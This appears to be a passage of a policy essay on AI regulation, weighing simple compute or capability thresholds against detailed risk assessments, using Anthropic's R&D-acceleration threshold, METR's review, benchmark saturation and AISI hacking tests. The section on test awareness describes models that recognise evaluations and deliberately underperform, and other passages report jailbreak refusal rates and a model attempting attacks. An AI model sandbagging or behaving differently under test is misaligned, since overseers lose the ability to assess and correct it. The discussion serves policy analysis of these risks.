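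The evidence at that time included a survey of employees. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence and asked Anthropic for measures that would give earlier warning.

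Other internal figures differ on how much AI helps. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic considers both figures too high as measures of productivity. Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much AI speeds up research, because researchers who work faster may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

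A controlled experiment would normally resolve such a disagreement, but these experiments are becoming harder to run. When METR (2026) compared software developers' work with and without AI, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up work was probably too low.

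### Measuring a change of pace

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's general capability index, an internal version of the one Epoch AI publishes. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's index places about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic plots the scores from its own version against time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first.

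A slope fitted to a short period is unreliable. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the company finishes one model a month, and scores vary randomly around the trend by about 3 points. Even if the earlier slope is known exactly, the estimated acceleration would range from about 1.4 to 2.6 with a year of new models, and from about 0.3 to 3.7 with six months of them. A longer period gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to produce one. The same trade-off arose when Aikman and colleagues averaged default rates over five or 20 years.

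### METR's assessment

METR had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

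METR estimated that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is close to the middle of that interval, so Anthropic could have been on either side of it. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's own earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

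Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who saw only released models could have concluded that progress had made one large jump, with no lasting change of pace.

The cause is even harder to establish than the pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 by which the ratio exceeds 1. That would be a substantial part, which is all the policy requires, but AI alone would not have doubled the pace.

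Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list or describe the important evidence it had to omit. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the disagreement.

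### Two announcements in two days

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in autumn 2026. Zinner compares the company's share prospectus with its two amendments and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the technical document released with the model.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report on models up to 15 July | AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
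| 26 October | Prospectus | The company may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has happened before, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

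The August position was already doubtful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the risk report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. The public statement was therefore accurate, but the estimate was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

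In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

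Anthropic said on 10 November that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card concerned a single model, so this does not strictly contradict it. Assessing a single model is appropriate for the first route. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, and Anthropic said the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. But the second route concerns the pace of improvement across many models, so a company can meet the threshold even if none of its models does so alone.

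The filing did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them. Anthropic had also kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the system card's conclusion because METR had published its estimate only days earlier. He called such decisions "a function of vibes" and said that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges whether the new model seems to have crossed a line.

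### Why the tests wear out

Part of the difficulty is that tests stop working as models improve. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, or stop registering gains in ability. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

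The statistical method behind the capability index shows what happens near the ceiling. In its simplest form, a model's chance of solving a task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises its success rate by 23 percentage points, to 73%. If ability is 4 units above difficulty, the model succeeds 98.2% of the time, and one more unit adds only 1.1 points. A few faulty questions could easily hide a gain that small.

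Developers can write harder tests, and an index can combine them with the old ones. But only a few models can attempt a new test, and its difficulty has to be estimated from their results. The newest part of the scale, which matters most for detecting acceleration, therefore has the least data behind it. By the spring of 2026, METR's tests of long software tasks were also near the limit of what they could measure. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks that take a person at least 16 hours.

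Scores also depend on how much computation the evaluator lets a model use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested AI agents on hacking exercises with different token budgets. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task they complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human working time to 14. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides the most advanced abilities.

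Newer models gained more from the extra budget, so for models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An effect of this size could decide whether Anthropic appears to have met its threshold. If a larger budget made the recent slope of an index 60% steeper and left the older slope unchanged, a measured acceleration of 1.25 would become 2. The effect on a general index may be smaller, because AISI's figures come from hacking tasks, where a model can check its own work. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

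Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes. A model that deliberately did badly on research tasks would make progress look slower than it was. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that test awareness undermines safety assessments most when a model is dangerously misaligned, because such a model has the most reason to behave differently under test.

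Test awareness resembles overfitting in that results from one set of tests predict results on similar tests but are a poor guide to real use. It has a different cause and needs a different remedy, because more data reduces overfitting, while adding tests that the model can recognise as tests only repeats the error. Saturation and small budgets are measurement faults that make strong models look weaker than they are. Developers come closest to true overfitting when they tune models to particular benchmarks, which raises the models' scores more than their general ability.

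Training compute avoids most of these faults. It has no ceiling, and a model cannot change it by behaving differently during tests. But METR found that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so a regulator who used compute to detect faster AI research would have missed it.

### Two readings of the decision

Advocates of simple rules can point out that the detailed rule did not settle the question it was written for. METR's published estimate of 1.9 was below the threshold, with a range that extended well above and below it. Anthropic then based its decision on forecasts that outsiders cannot see. A rule that leaves this much to judgement lets a company decide what suits it. Mowshowitz now expects developers to reinterpret a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it has not. Such thresholds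 were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do, so that it would not have to decide under pressure to release a model.

Using forecasts was consistent with the rule, though, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. By the time the index shows faster progress, the research that caused it is already finished, so waiting for certainty would have guaranteed a late decision. Anthropic also chose the more cautious option when it was uncertain, as it had when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone build a biological weapon.

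The second reading is that the detailed rule identified a danger that a limit on compute or loss would not have. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, so a simple measure did register a change of pace. But the danger lies in how a company does its research, and loss doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the better methods. Anthropic's threshold depends on who does the research, because people may lose track of it as AI systems do more of it.

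An index of general ability can also miss gains in a model's ability to do AI research. The August risk report described Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the general index, about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rule based on the index would have treated Model 2 as a minor update.

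The second reading overstates the rule's value if it implies that the rule gave early warning. Anthropic may have met the threshold by mid-July, almost four months before it announced the decision. People who study the question closely were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

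A simpler version of the same rule might have given an earlier answer. Anthropic could have agreed to increase monitoring once its central estimate of the acceleration passed 1.5, without first deciding how much of it was due to AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in late September, and the private August estimate was close to 2. Such a rule would cause more false alarms, since some of METR's alternative analyses gave figures barely above 1, but these are acceptable in a trigger for closer monitoring. The rule would still depend on hundreds of benchmarks, and someone would have to keep replacing the ones that models had mastered.

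## One measure for several dangers: cyber-attack, biology and loss of control

Anthropic's threshold covers one danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess at least four dangers in every model the Code covers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and repeat the process until the model's risk is acceptable in every category. A simple rule would need one measure that ranks models correctly on all of these risks.

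### The case against a single measure

If one model is better at hacking and another knows more about biological weapons, any single ranking must put them in the wrong order on one of the two dangers. That error is bias, so the Bank's argument about small samples doesn't answer it.

Averaging different abilities can also hide a danger. A model that is expert at hacking and hopeless at biology gets a middling general score, but its ignorance of biology doesn't make it less useful to a hacker. Basel I could safely underestimate the risk of CCC-C loans because spare capital on safe loans covered the losses, but spare safeguards against one AI danger can't make up for weak safeguards against another.

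Even with a perfect measure of total danger, a regulator wouldn't know which safeguards to require, because different dangers need different ones. Filters can block questions about pathogens, but keeping an agent from breaking out of a test environment requires better isolation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code therefore has developers define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It also encourages targeted methods, such as reducing biosecurity risks while keeping a model useful for medicine, and acknowledges that these take more technical effort.

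How much these objections matter depends on how often the rankings differ in practice.

### How well one number predicts many test scores

To reach the sixfold estimate of yearly efficiency gains, Ho and colleagues first had to build a general capability index. Their formula, like the one behind Anthropic's index, predicts a model's score from the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. It lets scores rise more sharply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. A single ability score per model has to account for its results on everything from maths to programming. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. The formula can still compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method with a different scale.

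Ho and colleagues' index, a single number per model, explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They had fitted the index to these same scores, so the percentages are probably somewhat too high.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a shared factor without assuming that there was one. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component gave positive and fairly similar weights to a wide range of benchmarks and accounted for about half of the variation. Most of the others were no larger than random data would produce, so much of the other half may be noise rather than real differences in skill. The psychologist Charles Spearman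 described a similar pattern in people's test scores in 1904. One factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in those scores.

A second component had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic appears to have given them this profile on purpose.

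Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second explanation.

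If the second explanation is right, the abilities stay correlated only while developers keep improving everything at once. A company could build a model that is good at hacking but has a low general score, and a rule that became stricter as the general score rose would give it a reason to do so.

### Why dangers may agree less than benchmarks do

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that these figures depend on the models tested. One set of results runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A regulator usually has to compare models released within a year or so of each other, and their rankings may vary much more from one benchmark to another.

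The benchmarks mostly test maths, programming and reasoning, while the Code addresses weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Correlations between Epoch's general index and the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, and nobody has established where in that range measures of dangerous abilities would fall. At least one such ability seems able to vary separately from a general index, since Anthropic's Model 2 was barely ahead on the company's own index but far ahead in its ability to substitute for the company's researchers.

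The index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its kind of task count twice, even though the models were the same. An index is therefore a simple rule only in its final form, because people have already made many choices about what counts as general ability.

### When a general measure beats a direct test

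Suppose a danger has a correlation of *r* with general ability across all models. A perfect measure of general ability then leaves 1 − *r*² of the variation in that danger unexplained. A direct test of the danger is short and noisy, so it also leaves some of the variation unexplained, say 0.3 (an invented figure).

| Correlation *r* | General measure leaves | Direct test leaves | Both together leave |
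|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the general measure is more accurate than the imaginary test, even though it contains no questions about the danger. At 0.6 it is much less accurate, and the two are equally accurate at about 0.84. According to figures from Ho and colleagues, a general score leaves 19% to 29% of the variation in ordinary benchmarks unexplained, so it would do at least as well as the imaginary test. For the benchmark whose correlation with Epoch's index was only 0.46, it would leave about 79% unexplained.

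The last column assumes that the regulator knows how much weight to give each measure and that the measures' errors are independent. In practice the regulator would have to estimate the weights without data from past catastrophes, because there have been none.

Real general measures are noisy too. If only 80% of the variation in general scores reflects real differences in ability, the error at a correlation of 0.9 rises from 0.19 to 0.35, and the direct test does better. For the general measure to do better, that share must be at least 86%. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise, so it is often unclear whether a higher rank means a better model. In Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with a score of 154 and a plausible range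 of 151.5 to 158.4. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked seventh with 149.9, but its range of 146.6 to 152.6 overlapped with Gemini 3 Pro's.

The comparison also changes when a regulator looks only at frontier models. If their general ability varies a third as much as that of all models, and everything else in the first row stays the same, the general measure leaves 68% of the remaining differences in danger unexplained and the direct test leaves 60%. Both do worse because the models are closer together, but the general measure is no longer the better of the two. Models with similar general ability differ mainly in their particular strengths, which a general measure cannot detect. A measure that ranks all models well can therefore be a poor choice for ranking frontier models, which a regulator most needs to tell apart.

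### The British hacking test

A recent result from AISI looks like strong evidence that a dangerous ability can increase sharply on its own. AISI planted a weak path in its earlier simulated networks for models to find. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no planted path and is better defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

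*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer as a test. However, the models had an easier task than real attackers would, because AISI switched off their safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

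Steady improvement can take a model from never completing an attack to always completing it. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 85% of the time will complete the attack less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 74% of the time. Epoch AI makes a similar point about benchmarks. If the curve that links general ability to scores is steep, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. The AISI result is therefore compatible with hacking ability that rises along with general ability. But a regulator with only a general score would have had little warning, because nobody knew where the steep part of the curve was until AISI ran the test.

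Hacking also involves several separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra, and success at simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. Success at avoiding detection hardly changed, at 51% and 52%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The detection scores may explain part of the difference, since an attacker has less need to avoid detection when nobody is defending the network.

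A single hacking score would conceal this weakness, but a regulator who scored every skill separately would have fewer tasks behind each score. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, had this problem with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it rested on one benchmark with 41 tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail, a score of 32% on 41 tasks would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

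The two hacking tests in that assessment ranked the models in the same order. On the benchmark, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Either score alone would have ranked these models correctly, although the large gaps between them made that easier.

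### Biology models with little training compute

Specialised biology models are harder to cover with a single measure. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and take far less compute to train than frontier chatbots. EvolutionaryScale reported that training its protein model ESM3 took just over 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

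President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 dealt with this by setting two thresholds. Companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A single threshold could not have replaced both. At 10^26 it would have missed ESM3, and at 10^23 it would have covered OpenAI's GPT-3, a general model from 2020 that took about 3 × 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

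A general capability index cannot score a model that only designs proteins, because such a model cannot answer maths questions or repair software. The EU's rules on systemic risk would probably not cover this kind of model either, because they apply to general-purpose models.

The American solution was still simple. Each threshold was one number, and the only other information needed was the kind of data a model had trained on, which its developer knows without having to estimate it. But there was no record of harm from which to calculate the lower number, and neither threshold separated protein models that would help a weapon-maker from those that would not. The uplift trials don't help with this, because they tested how much chatbots help novices, while a protein model is probably most useful to people who already know biology.

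### Ability, disposition and deployment

A model's danger also depends on how it tends to behave and how its developer releases it. The law firm BCLP explains that an appendix to the Code lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, separately from propensities, such as lawlessness and misalignment with human intent. CSET gives hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, as another example.

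Leading models can differ widely in their dispositions, as tests by the firm Artificial Analysis show. The firm measures how often a model guesses, instead of admitting ignorance, on questions it cannot answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

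Carbon ranked first on the firm's general index when it published the October results, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November, but Astra guessed more than five times as often as Carbon. Carbon also guessed more than Argon, although it scored nine points higher on the index. The firm tested the models at different effort settings, which may explain some of the gap. Guessing is far less serious than a catastrophe, but these results make it hard to believe that a general score could replace a test of disposition. Anthropic's simulations suggest a similar problem for loss of control, because Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 and behaved much better.

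The same model can be deployed as two different products. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic explained that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. The two would score the same on training compute, pretraining loss and a general index.

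A detailed set of capability tests would have the same problem if developers ran it on the model without its safeguards, as AISI did with Zero Energy. The problem therefore comes from measuring only the model, and it affects both simple and detailed rules. A simple question, such as whether the public can use the model without a biology filter, would distinguish Fable from Mythos better than any capability test.

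Safeguards can also improve as models become more capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Astra is more capable at hacking, it was about five times less likely to help on each attempt. An attacker can try again, however, so it is not five times safer. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations, which should make repeated attempts easier to catch.

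Kimi K3 was less capable and less well protected. It completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems in the joint assessment, and Moonshot planned to release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run it. A criminal might get more help from K3 than from a far stronger model that refuses, even though a ranking by ability would place K3 lower.

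### Whether a crude measure can find the models worth examining

Supporters of a crude measure can accept all of this and still defend it as a first filter. But how well it filters also depends on the correlation between general ability and the danger in question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both follow bell curves and that the models to worry about are the top 5% on that danger. A filter that selects the top 20% of models by general ability would miss about 2% of the models to worry about at a correlation of 0.9, and about 32% at 0.6. At 0.6, it would have to select about two-thirds of all models to miss only 2%.

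A better version of the defence doesn't need a high correlation. A model too weak to carry out an attack can do little damage, even if it is reckless or has no safeguards. If serious harm always requires a certain level of general ability, a filter at that level will catch every model capable of it, even if the models above that level differ widely in how dangerous they are. This is plausible for loss of control, since an AI would need many different skills to escape human control and stay free. It fails for specialised biology models, which may be dangerous without any general ability. A compute threshold also has to keep falling to stay at the same level of ability, because training becomes more efficient.

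The Code itself uses crude triggers before detailed assessment. During a model's development and use, developers run lighter tests at set points, which they may define by time, training compute, the compute used to run the model, or who has access. The results help determine whether a broader or deeper assessment follows, and every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market. An access trigger is as simple as a compute trigger, but it responds to changes in deployment that compute does not reflect.

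The independent experts who led the drafting of this chapter for the European Commission objected to the EU's compute threshold for a different reason. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggested that the Commission update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest it and explore thresholds based on capability. A capability threshold would measure danger more directly than compute does, but a threshold based on general capability would still not show which danger a model posed.

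A regulator could instead use several crude triggers and examine any model that sets off at least one. One might cover general-purpose models above a certain level of ability, another might use the lower compute threshold for biology models, and a third might apply when a company removes a safeguard or releases a model's weights. This would catch models that a single trigger misses, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each trigger independently flagged 10% of harmless models, the three together would flag 27%. The closer examination would have to test for each danger separately, because a model that needs a biology filter may need no extra protection against escape.
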